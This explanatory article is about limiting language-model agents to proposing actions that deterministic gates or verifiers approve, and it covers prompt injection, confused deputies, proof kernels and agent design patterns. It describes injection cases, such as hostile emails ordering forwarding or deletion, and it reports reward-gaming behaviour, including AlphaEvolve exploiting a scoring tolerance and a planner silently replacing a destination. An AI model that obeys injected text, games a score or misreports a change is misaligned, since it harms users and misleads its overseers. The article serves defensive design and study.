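# How much usefulness survives when language models may only propose and never act

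## What it means for a model to propose and not act

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. By itself it cannot send an email, pay a bill or delete a file. Developers make such actions possible by connecting the model to tools, which are software functions such as "read the calendar" or "send a message". The combination is usually called an agent. Agents now write code, sort mail and make bookings, and in doing so they read a lot of text from strangers, some of whom want to take control of the agent. One family of defences limits what the model can do if it is fooled. These defences treat everything the model writes as a suggestion, and separate, conventional software determines what happens. That software also blocks some things the user wanted, and how many tasks go undone as a result is an open question.

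### The agent loop

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, describes the cycle that most agents run. The application sends the model the user's request and a list of the available tools, with the inputs each one takes. The model then either answers in plain language or produces a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs. If the model requests a tool, the application runs the function, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer. For example, if the user asks how many appointments they have today, the model requests a calendar look-up for today's date, receives the entries and replies with a count.

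*How tool use works*, from Claude's maker Anthropic, states that "the model never runs anything on its own." Usually the developer's code performs the operation the model requests. For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic's servers perform it, and the developer's program typically sees the call only after it is complete, too late to stop it.

This sense of proposing is too thin to be useful, because it applies to every language model, even though the program that receives the model's requests may decide nothing. Costa and colleagues write out the simplest such program, which they call a basic planner, in eight lines of pseudocode. If the model requests a call, the planner makes it. The planner has no way to refuse, so the model's output determines what happens just as surely as if the model made the calls itself.

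A proposal is any model output that requests an action but has no effect until other software carries it out. Authority is the power to decide that a proposed action goes ahead. A gate is deterministic code, which always gives the same answer to the same input, that checks each proposed action against a policy (a set of written rules) and permits or refuses it. Here, a model only proposes when a gate holds authority over every consequential action, meaning any action whose side effects matter, such as sending, paying or deleting. Harmless look-ups can go through unchecked, but Costa and colleagues point out that outsiders may be able to observe a tool call and its inputs, so even a web search can reveal information.

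The same split appears in mainstream software design. *A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software* (Yu, Rabhi and colleagues, 2026) assigns the decision to request an action to one component and its authorisation and execution to another. The paper warns that this separation is only logical until the two components also have separate credentials and privileges. If the process that runs the model also holds the password to the bank account, a gate on the "pay" tool protects very little.

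### Who decides

The decision to run an agent's action can rest with the model alone, a second model, a person, or fixed code. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, offers all four. In bypass mode, nearly everything the model requests runs, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in this mode, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In manual mode, the user must approve most edits and commands. In auto mode, a second model, a classifier, reviews them instead. In every mode, the program also checks permission rules that deny an action, ask the user about it, or allow it, in that order, and applies the first rule that matches. A deny rule on file-deletion commands therefore blocks them even in bypass mode, whatever reasons the model gives.

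The basic planner does not meet the definition because it proposes actions but has no gate. When Costa and colleagues switched off the policy checks in tests, every planner they tried let practical attacks through, including the one they had designed for security.

A gate that consults a model is a harder case. *StepGuard* (2026) inserts a guard model just before each of an agent's tools runs, and auto mode does much the same in a commercial product. The gate can block an action, so the model that proposed it no longer has authority over it. But that authority has passed to another model, which also works by reading text and makes mistakes. In Anthropic's own test, auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, then attacked it with synthetic cases designed to evade it, and after repairs it still missed 7% of them, down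 from 12%. Anthropic cautions that this is not the miss rate on real traffic, which contains far fewer attacks of that kind, and that a classifier "does not eliminate risk". Under the definition, this arrangement counts as a second model deciding, however deterministic the code around it. Mixed systems have to be judged action by action. Claude Code applies its fixed rules before the classifier, except for very broad permissions, so code decides whatever a rule settles and a model decides the rest.

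A chatbot with no tools also only proposes, because its output has no effect until a person with the authority to act follows its advice. But there is still no gate, and a person who follows every piece of advice does the same job as the eight-line program. Human approval also has its own problems, such as fatigue. And a plain reply can sometimes have an effect before anyone follows it. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, note that links embedded in an agent's answer can carry private information out, which makes showing such an answer a consequential action.

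### Prompt injection, and why instructions do not enforce anything

In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails comes from an attacker and contains an instruction to forward the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. If the model follows that instruction, it produces a well-formed request to send an email, and a basic planner sends it. This is prompt injection, in which a model reads third-party text as data but follows it as an instruction. A gate that permits mail only to addresses the user has named would refuse the call without having to detect the attack.

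A simpler remedy is to tell the model, in its standing instructions, to ignore any orders it finds in emails. This often helps, but it can't enforce the rule, because language models work directly on text and have no formal way of telling instructions from data, as Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *AgentDojo*. The developer's warning and the attacker's order arrive through the same channel, and the output depends on both. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues make a similar point about training models to resist injections and using other models to detect them, which both make attacks harder but guarantee nothing. Anthropic likewise says that instructions in a prompt shape what Claude tries to do but do not change what Claude Code allows.

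A message that reaches a model through its stored memory may claim to come from an administrator. The wording cannot establish whether this is true, but code outside the model can check a signature. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), an external monitor of this kind rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records, and in 1,350 trials it removed no file outside the scope it had been given. The paper notes that these checks are deterministic by construction, so the perfect score shows that the code works as intended, not how well it would withstand new attacks.

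A fair objection is that the best models now seldom fall for injections. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs, an outside firm commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, and the average success rate was only 0.09% with the safeguards off. (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave way in 19.03% of attempts with full access, and in 5.83% with its own automatic reviewer on.) But the attacks had been tuned against an older Claude model, and a determined attacker would tune them against the current one. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) simulates such an attacker. In its simulation, every stack of model-based guardrails fails 100% of the time, while a monitor tied to the task allows no severe actions. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the simulation assumes how the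 guardrails wear down. A gate's advantage over a robust model is that, for the actions its rules cover, its decisions do not depend on how inventive the next attack is.

### Three older ideas

Computer security had this problem long before language models. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one machine, and any of them might write a hostile program. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) described a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do. The monitor must be impossible to tamper with or bypass, and small enough to analyse and test completely. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, Anderson equates that last condition with being provably correct.

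The requirement that the gate be small enough to verify is the best argument for keeping language models out of it. Anderson faulted one operating system of the day because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to verify, and a model with billions of numerical parameters is much harder to verify. The rule against bypassing the gate is also a problem, because many current gates check only the tools that a developer has declared. *Kairos* (2026) points out that a script the agent writes and then runs escapes them. The claim that such a gate checks every action therefore rests on an assumption about how someone has set up the system.

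*Agenra* (2026) follows Anderson's design. Its monitor checks tool calls before they run and is meant to block forbidden calls even when the agent proposes them deliberately. The functions in the monitor's core have machine-checked proofs, but these can't make up for a missing rule. They also don't help if a trusted address book returns the wrong address, because the monitor will correctly apply its rule to the false entry.

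The principle of least privilege, from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), is that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. An agent that only summarises mail does not need a tool for sending it, and without that tool it could not carry out the injected order in the example above. But the user in the example wanted the summary sent, so the job required the dangerous privilege. In such cases, a restriction starts to make the agent less useful.

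*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident with a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare. Staff had given the compiler permission to write files in a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it open the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

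The system did check access, and it applied its rule correctly. Hardy attributes the failure to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user and the licence, with no way to state which one it was using. His remedy is the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that entitles its holder to use a particular object. The user passes the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of a name, so a user without a ticket for the billing file cannot pass it as the output file.

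An agent with access to a mailbox is a deputy in the same position. It acts with the user's authority, but text from strangers can influence whom it writes to and what it sends. A gate that checks only whether the agent may send email repeats Tymshare's mistake. The monitor in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, which had rejected every forged record, had the same weakness. In 31 of 42 trials that set up a confused deputy, it allowed files inside the permitted scope to be deleted. To do better, a gate must check where a request and its inputs came from as well as what the request is.

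### AgentDojo and its two measures

Most of the evidence on how much gates reduce usefulness comes from one benchmark, AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues built in 2024. It simulates workplaces with 74 tools and 97 user tasks, some of which need up to 18 tool calls in a row. It also includes 27 attacker goals, and pairing each one with every user task in the same workplace yields 629 security cases.

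| Setting | User tasks | Attacker goals | Pairs | A typical user task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 | Count today's appointments |
| Slack (team messaging) | 21 | 5 | 105 | Invite a colleague whose address is on her website |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | Book the cheapest top-rated hotel in London |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | Pay the bill in a given file |

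For each task, a fixed function compares the simulated world before and after the run, checks the agent's answer, and returns pass or fail. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because an injection that works on the agent might also work on the judge. The benchmark has since grown, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 pairs.

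The completion rate is the share of tasks that the system finishes correctly. Debenedetti and colleagues measure it both with and without an attack. Under attack, a run counts only if the agent solves the task and the attack has no side effects. The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal.

Neither number means much alone. A gate that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, and an incompetent agent has a rate close to zero. In 2024 the more capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weak models often failed at the attacker's task too. Ungated agents also fail at some tasks for reasons unrelated to security. When AgentDojo was released, every model solved less than 66% of its tasks. That figure is far out of date, but it shows why the usefulness lost to a gate has to be measured as the difference between the same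 model's results with and without it, not as the distance from 100%.

AgentDojo probably understates somewhat how much gates reduce an agent's usefulness. *StepGuard* also tests on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark that puts more weight on long workflows, plans that change along the way, and helpful third-party instructions that the agent should follow. A gate that stops untrusted text from steering the agent will also block some of these instructions.

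## Tasks where code can check the result itself

A gate controls whether an action may go ahead. For some tasks, code can also check whether the model's answer is right. A gate that lets an agent email a summary to a manager doesn't establish that the summary is accurate, and a correct answer can still be unsafe to handle. Anthropic generated 13 million lines of code that prove Fermat's Last Theorem in a form a computer can check, and asked the mathematician who writes the blog Xena to look at them. The mathematician opened them only inside a sandbox, which isolates a program from the rest of the machine, because AI-written code could in theory delete every file on the machine (Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026).

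When code can check the answer, limiting models to proposals reduces their usefulness very little. A perfect checker blocks only wrong answers, so the only loss is the time spent producing and checking them, whereas a permission check sometimes blocks things the user wanted. The main difficulty is finding a checker that tests for the right thing.

### Two hundred tries at one problem

Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 1 time in 50, so anyone who trusts a single answer will be wrong 98% of the time. If the model instead makes 200 independent attempts and code checks each one, the chance that they all fail is 0.98^200, or about 1.8%. The chance of at least one correct answer is therefore about 98%, and on average four of the 200 are correct. The model is no better than before, and the whole gain comes from code that can pick out the correct answers.

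This calculation assumes that the checker never makes mistakes. If it wrongly accepts 1 in 100 bad answers, it will pass about two of them along with the four good ones, and a third of what it accepts will be wrong. If it wrongly accepts 5 in 100, it will pass about ten bad answers, and most of what it accepts will be wrong. Extra tries don't help, because they add good and bad answers in the same proportion. A weaker proposer therefore needs a more accurate checker.

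Whether the tries are independent matters just as much. A success rate of 1 in 50 could mean that the model solves half of the problems 1 time in 25 and never solves the others. Two hundred tries per problem would then solve about 50% of the problems, rather than the 98% expected if every try on every problem had an independent 1 in 50 chance.

### A small program that accepts or rejects proofs

Mathematics comes closest to having a perfect checker. Lean is a programming language in which people or models can write a theorem and its proof precisely enough for a computer to check every step. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that Lean's developers built it around a small trusted component, the kernel, which has to check every proof before it counts. The kernel accepts or rejects a proof regardless of who wrote it or how many attempts failed first. Like Anderson's reference monitor,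 it is small enough to analyse completely, but it checks whether a result is proved instead of controlling access to a file.

Some answers are so easy to check that they don't need Lean. The Jacobian conjecture concerned functions built from polynomials that take several numbers and return equally many. It said that such a function can be reversed if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the function stretches space around each point, is the same nonzero number everywhere. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that in July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge posted a three-dimensional counterexample he had found using Anthropic's model Fable. Its determinant is always −2, yet several inputs give the same output, so no function can undo it. Finding it had been hard for decades, but other mathematicians could verify it easily because the formula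 fits in a single social media post, as Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* notes. The two-dimensional case is still open.

Longer arguments do need a proof checker, and several appeared in quick succession in the second half of 2026. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that OpenAI's model Astra produced ten results with Lean proofs at the start of August, including results on sphere packing and a problem relevant to cryptography. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that 10,000 of its agents had resolved a Millennium Prize problem by showing that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up". According to Quanta Magazine, Lean had checked that result too.

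*Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), a post on the physics blog 4 gravitons, reports that OpenAI announced a proof in late October that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. Physicists have long used theories of this kind to describe the strong nuclear force, but nobody had shown that the four-dimensional version makes sense as rigorous mathematics. Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs, checked the proof. The proof does not establish the "mass gap", which the corresponding Millennium Prize problem also requires.

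In December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture was that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere must also match the ordinary sphere smoothly, meaning without creases or kinks. One counterexample is enough to refute it. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof of the conjecture's negation that uses only the standard axioms and skips no steps. The six accompanying papers, dated 4 December, also argue that infinitely many such "exotic" spheres exist, but the Lean proof does not cover that claim.

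The papers give two routes to the disproof, and only one of them has a Lean proof. The other builds on methods that Morrison helped to develop. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) was delighted but said of the unformalised route, "so maybe it is nonsense!", and invited other people to point their AIs at formalising it. A written proof from a model can now count as provisional until a proof assistant's kernel has accepted a formal version, whereas a few years ago a mathematician would have read the paper first.

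The computing power needed to check a proof depends on the proof's size. One new kernel checks all 2.5 million lines of Mathlib, Lean's main library, in about 100 seconds. But when the mathematician behind Xena tried to check Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Even that takes little effort compared with asking people to read 13 million lines.

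### When the kernel is wrong

A kernel can itself have bugs. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open question about whole numbers, and the Lean kernel accepted it. de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel lacked a necessary check. An independently written checker, nanoda, also accepted the disproof, because the week-old version in use had an unrelated bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix within about an hour after someone reported the bug to them.

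Experts disagree about what this implies for using several checkers. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. De Moura, Lean's chief architect, points out that the false proof needed two different bugs in two programs, so a second checker still makes mistakes less likely if users keep both up to date. Paulson's observation is weaker evidence than it sounds because, according to Breitner, very few bugs of this kind turned up in Lean before 2026, so independent checkers had few chances to catch one.

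In October, de Moura (2026) announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean users can now recheck a proof with four additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it is consistent, which means that it will never accept a proof of a false statement. Claude wrote both the kernel and its consistency proof under Breitner's close supervision. The official Lean kernel checked the proof, so nobody has to trust Claude that it is correct. The result still depends on some assumptions, including that the set theory behind the proof is consistent and that the compiler used to turn con-leche into a running program is sound. To reduce the risk from the compiler, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and a verification tool to prove that the two versions match.

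In November, Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question about prime numbers, and people hurried to check it with con-leche. A model under pressure to produce a proof might look for a bug in the kernel instead. Breitner has not yet seen an agent try this unless someone told it to. That is reassuring about current models but is little evidence about future ones, and AI has become very good at finding such bugs.

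### A correct proof of the wrong theorem

A kernel establishes that a proof proves a given formal statement, but not that the statement means what people think it means. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It says that for natural numbers a, b and c, and any n of at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is harmless because nobody can prove the false statement, and the failure will show that something is wrong.

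A statement that is too easy is more dangerous. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote one on purpose. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Instead of an exact equation, Karazoupis used subtraction, which stops at zero in Lean's natural numbers, so 6 − 20 is 0. The primes 3 and 3 then satisfy the statement for every even number from 6 up, including 20. Six kernels correctly accepted the proof, because the statement as written is true, but it isn't Goldbach's conjecture. Of the 999,998 even numbers that Karazoupis tested, 3 and 3 add up to only one, which is 6.

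Accidental mismatches also happen in serious work. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of their theorems came with Lean code. Xena counts around 38 for which the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proves the main theorem.

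The Yang–Mills proof shows how much work it can take to rule out a mismatch between the theorem a computer checks and the theorem announced. Five outside experts reviewed the proof and described their checks in a series of public statements, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported that they were comparing the formal definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. By 25 November, Douglas and colleagues had found that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed. They said the hard question was whether OpenAI had proved the theorem it announced, not whether the proof was valid, "which a computer settles".

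This was still far less work than checking the proof by hand, but there can be much more than a few lines to check. A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize problem, currently relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib lacks. The company Axiom has a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions in a library that AI wrote. Xena reports never having met anyone who claims to have checked all of them, and argues that the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

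Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) make a related complaint in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, arguing that OpenAI's Lean proof of the Navier–Stokes result does not match the written proof in its paper. They also prove that, in general, resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than any problem a computer can solve. Their criticism affects what readers can conclude about the paper, but if the formal statement is right, the Lean proof establishes the theorem even if the written proof has a gap. Their general result covers all possible texts, so it does not prevent experts from settling what one particular theorem says.

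### Searching for a high score

A checker that returns a number can do more than accept or reject. It can show which wrong answers are getting better. FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, used this to look for mathematical constructions. One of its targets was the cap set problem, which asks how many points one can choose from a certain grid without any three lying on a line. The system worked in a loop:

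1. A language model wrote a short program for choosing points.
2. Ordinary code ran the program, threw out invalid sets and scored the rest by size.
3. The system stored the programs that scored well and put some of them in the model's next prompt, so that the model could try to improve on them.

Most of the programs were useless, but the search still found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions. The largest previously known set had 496.

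AlphaEvolve, from the same company in 2025, applied the loop to much longer programs. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. It also improved job scheduling in Google's data centres, where the score came from a simulator. More recent work also uses the checker to train the proposer. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), a model writes programs, a verifier tries to prove that they meet a specification, and the result becomes the model's reward. The environment records the verifier's results itself and ignores anything the model writes about its own success. The model also can't edit the specification to make the problem easier.

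However, a search that tries enough candidates will find and exploit any flaw in the scoring code. In 2025, the mathematician Terence Tao and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on dozens of problems. Tao described one in which they asked for a shape whose corners each had four other corners at exactly the same distance. Their code treated distances as equal if they agreed to high precision. AlphaEvolve put many of the points in almost the same place, so the code counted their different distances as equal and gave an invalid solution a high score. Exact arithmetic closes this kind of loophole, but the people writing the scoring code have to think of using it.

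Software tests have the same weakness. Suppose a programmer asks for code that recognises leap years and tests it on 2023, 2024 and 2028. A program that checks only whether the year is divisible by four will pass, but it will wrongly call 2100 a leap year. A formal proof covers every input instead of a few samples, so *SWE-Proof* (2026) gives a coding agent a verifier to use on its own work while it tries to fix real software problems. But a proof would catch the leap-year error only if someone had written down the full rule.

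### Plans and robots

A plan is correct if each step is possible when its turn comes and the last step reaches the goal. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati et al., 2024) describes a design, called LLM-Modulo, that checks for this. A language model proposes a complete plan, and a set of external critics examines it. Some of the critics are conventional programs that simulate the plan against a formal description of the world. If they find a fault, such as a step that moves a block from under another one, the system reports it to the model, which tries again. The system returns a plan only when every critic responsible for correctness accepts it. The guarantee of correctness depends on the accuracy of the formal description, which people have to check.

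In tests with GPT-4, now a very old model, feedback from such a checker raised the share of block-stacking problems solved from about a third to 82% within 15 rounds. The same method solved only about 10% when the puzzle's familiar words were disguised. The checker worked equally well on both versions, but the model proposed anything close to a solution less often on the disguised one. This is the same failure of independence as in the example of 200 tries.

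Nguyen reports in *VerAct* that having models check their own plans made performance 41% worse. Confusion about time accounted for 62.9% of the problems and arithmetic errors for 33.5%. VerAct therefore has the model propose each action and a symbolic checker decide whether it is safe, using explicit rules such as medication limits, spending thresholds and steps that must come first. Across 28,080 episodes with four models, the system succeeded 80.1% of the time without violating any constraint, while guardrails based on generated code succeeded 15.4% of the time.

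The 80.1% success rate is more impressive than the zero because it shows that the model could still do most of its work under the rules. The zero mainly shows that the code works as intended, as does the external monitor's perfect score against forged records. Medication limits and spending thresholds also suit this design unusually well, because checking them only requires comparing numbers.

*Physical Agentic AI* (Liu, Sadikoglu et al., 2026) applies the idea to robots, where a mistaken action may be impossible to undo. A language model plans the mission, but only a deterministic program, the orchestrator, is connected to the robots' controls. Before each step, the orchestrator confirms that the robot has the requested skill, the inputs are valid and match what the user asked for, the step comes next in the workflow, the robot is in a suitable state, and any information the step needs has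 arrived. If the initial plan fails these checks, the model gets one chance to revise it.

In a simulated rescue mission, a drone looks for a victim and a ground rover drives to the location it finds. The location is not yet known when the model makes its plan, so nothing in the prompt can confirm it. Liu and colleagues ran 20 missions under four conditions with the same model. Eight of the missions had a deliberate fault, such as a missing robot or a corrupted location.

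| Condition | Steps naming a real skill with valid inputs | Steps wrongly sent to a robot | Faults blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No list of skills | 51% | 53% | 0 of 8 |
| List of skills in the prompt | 96% | 23% | 0 of 8 |
| Skills and workflow rules in the prompt | 96% | 23% | 0 of 8 |
| Same prompt, with the orchestrator enforcing the rules | 96% | 0% | 8 of 8 |

Better information improved the plans a lot, but adding the rules to the prompt did nothing to stop the remaining errors. When the victim's location arrived corrupted, the model without enforcement tried to estimate the position from the surrounding text and sent the rover anyway. Across the eight faulty missions, six of the bad commands made a robot move. None did with the orchestrator in charge. The orchestrator also blocked nothing in the 12 ordinary missions, so in this test it prevented no useful work and added only about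 a second of planning.

Giving the planner more information also made some mistakes harder to spot. Liu and colleagues asked a second crew, made up of a humanoid and a four-legged robot, to carry a red cube to a rooftop helipad that did not exist. A planner with little information invented a skill, an error any check would catch. The best-informed planner replaced the helipad with a real location, the drop-off point, without reporting the change. Every part of that command was valid, so the orchestrator caught the mistake only because it also compares the destination with the user's request.

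These are small experiments. With eight faults, a perfect score is statistically compatible with a true detection rate as low as 68%. The 20 missions for the second crew used stand-ins for the robots, and only two trials used real hardware. The planner also chose from four workflows, so the results don't show how often an orchestrator would interfere with a more varied job. The orchestrator checks only commands, so it would approve every step even if the humanoid dropped the cube.

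### Work that has no checker

Even in mathematics, people must judge some things that the kernel does not check. SiliconANGLE noted that mathematicians still had to decide whether Astra's ten results mattered. Douglas and colleagues found that the Yang–Mills proof did not properly credit the earlier work it rests on, a fault that proof checkers do not detect.

Code can check almost nothing that matters in an essay or a business strategy. It can count the words, confirm that a quotation appears in its source and recalculate a budget, but it can't determine whether the argument is persuasive or whether a competitor will respond by cutting prices. If a model writes 200 versions of an essay, someone has to read them all, which would take about 33 hours at ten minutes each. A second model could do the reading, but it would approve some bad essays. If it wrongly approves 5 in 100 bad essays and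 only 1 essay in 50 is good, most of the essays it recommends will be bad.

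## Fixed menus, fixed plans and two separated models

Even when code can't check whether an answer is right, it can limit the damage a hostile answer does. In June 2025 Beurer-Kellner and colleagues set out six designs to do this. They think a general-purpose agent built on the current kind of language model is unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so every design deliberately gives up some tasks. All six follow the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

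The first five designs below are ordered roughly from least to most freedom for the model. The sixth guards against hostile text in the user's own request.

### Choosing from a menu

In the most restrictive design, the action-selector, developers write a list of permitted actions and the model only picks from it. A shop's chatbot might fetch a link to the customer's last order or open the page for changing a password. When a customer writes "I can't log in", the model picks the password page and code opens it. The model never sees the result of the action, so nothing in an order record or on a web page can influence it.

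An attacker who controls the customer's message can still make the model pick the wrong item. If the actions have blanks, such as a database query with a space for a product name, the attacker can also influence what goes into them. But the developers approved every item on the list.

The design rules out tasks that require the model to read what a tool returns. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find the tax-related PDFs on a computer and move them into one folder. A menu can include a command that moves files, but the model can't open a file to see whether it concerns tax. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that the developers would have to build most of the work into the commands, and that the assistant would lose most of the fuzzy searching that language models are good at.

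### Planning before reading

In the plan-then-execute design, the model writes a list of tool calls before it sees any outside data, and the software then permits only those calls. The plan is in effect a policy that the model writes before any outsider can influence it.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an assistant to "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe". The plan has two calls. The first reads today's calendar, and the second sends an email to John Doe's address, with the body left blank. The model fills in the body after reading the calendar. If a stranger has sent an invitation containing an order to delete the mailbox, the mailbox is not deleted, because the plan contains no deletion.

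The stranger can still influence whatever the plan leaves blank, here the whole body of the email. These blanks are more dangerous when the tools are more powerful. For example, a plan to tidy up files might permit only searching and moving, but an injection could still make the model search for confidential files and move them to a public network drive.

*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends applying the principle of least privilege to each step. If the plan is to add up some costs and then email the total, the email tool should be unavailable during the addition. This matters most when a second model carries out the steps and has some choice in how to do them.

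A fixed plan also prevents an agent from adapting to what it finds. For example, an agent that queries a database can't try another query if the first result doesn't answer the question. Del Rosario and colleagues suggest letting the planner write a new plan when a step fails. That recovers some tasks, but if the planner reads the text returned by the failed step, an outsider can once again influence the plan.

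### One document at a time

When a model reads many untrusted documents, one hostile document could affect how it treats the others. The map-reduce design, named after a method for splitting up large computations, gives each document to a separate model that has no dangerous tools. Each model returns an answer in a narrow format, such as yes or no, and a later step combines the answers.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues imagine an agent that finds this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. One model per file decides whether the file is an invoice, and another model writes the email. An attacker can get a hostile file sent to accounts, but could have done the same with a fake invoice. The attacker can't use the file to make the agent open other files or change where the email goes. This holds only if the model that writes the email attaches the files without reading them.

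The design works for sorting, counting and scoring. It fails when the answer depends on several documents together, such as whether two invoices are duplicates, unless the narrow format happens to include the relevant details.

### A planner and a reader

The map-reduce design is a special case of an older, more general one. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, splits the work between two models, a planner and a reader, and conventional software that he calls the controller. The planner receives the user's request and proposes actions, but never receives text from outsiders. The reader processes that text but has no tools, and the design assumes that it could turn hostile at any moment. The controller runs the tools and passes values between the models under names such as VAR1.

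The request to send the schedule would go like this:

1. The planner asks for today's calendar. The controller fetches it, stores it as VAR1 and tells the planner only that VAR1 now exists.
2. The planner asks the reader to turn VAR1 into a short list. The controller replaces the name with the calendar's contents, sends them to the reader and stores the reply as VAR2.
3. The planner asks for an email to John Doe with VAR2 as the body. The controller inserts the text and sends the email.

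The planner has set up an email without access to its contents. An instruction hidden in the calendar can reach the reader model, but that model can only return text, which the controller never shows to the planner.

Willison allows one exception, for when the reader sorts an email into one of a fixed set of categories. Code can then confirm that the output is exactly one of those categories and pass it to the planner. This is a simple form of endorsement, which means relabelling an untrusted value as trusted after a check. The check ensures that the output contains no hidden instructions, but not that the category is correct, so an attacker can still cause an email to be misclassified.

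Costa and colleagues turned the passing of names into an algorithm. Whenever a tool returns a result, the software stores it under an unused name and adds only the name to the planner's conversation. When the planner requests a call that includes the name, the software swaps in the stored value just before making the call. Some tasks, such as forwarding the three latest emails unchanged, don't need a reader because the planner only has to pass on a name.

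A planner is less useful when it can't see the data. Costa and colleagues measured the loss by running AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, without attacks or policy checks. An ordinary agent completed 84% of the tasks, averaged over the four settings. When the software hid every result and provided no reader, the rate fell to 47%, and some of those successes were guesses. Their own planner, Fides, completed 61%. It hides only untrusted values, has a reader and can reveal a hidden value to itself.

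Much of the remaining loss came from the model rather than the design, because GPT-4o often failed to use the reader when it should have. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, Fides came within about 6 percentage points of the ordinary agent.

Letting the planner reveal hidden values makes it less secure. With policy checks off, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against Fides. AgentDojo also counted 12 successes against the planner that hid everything, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and concluded that none was a real injection.

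Willison called the two-model proposal "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that leaks untrusted text to the planner undoes the protection. It also assumes that the user's request is safe, which is false if the user has pasted text from a hostile website. The reader model's output also eventually reaches a person, and it might persuade them to copy private data into a web page.

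### Writing the whole program first

Instead of proposing one step at a time, the planner can write a complete program before any tool runs. For the schedule, the program might be:

```
schedule = read_calendar("today")
summary = reader("Set this out as a short list", schedule)
send_email(to="john.doe@company.com", body=summary)
```

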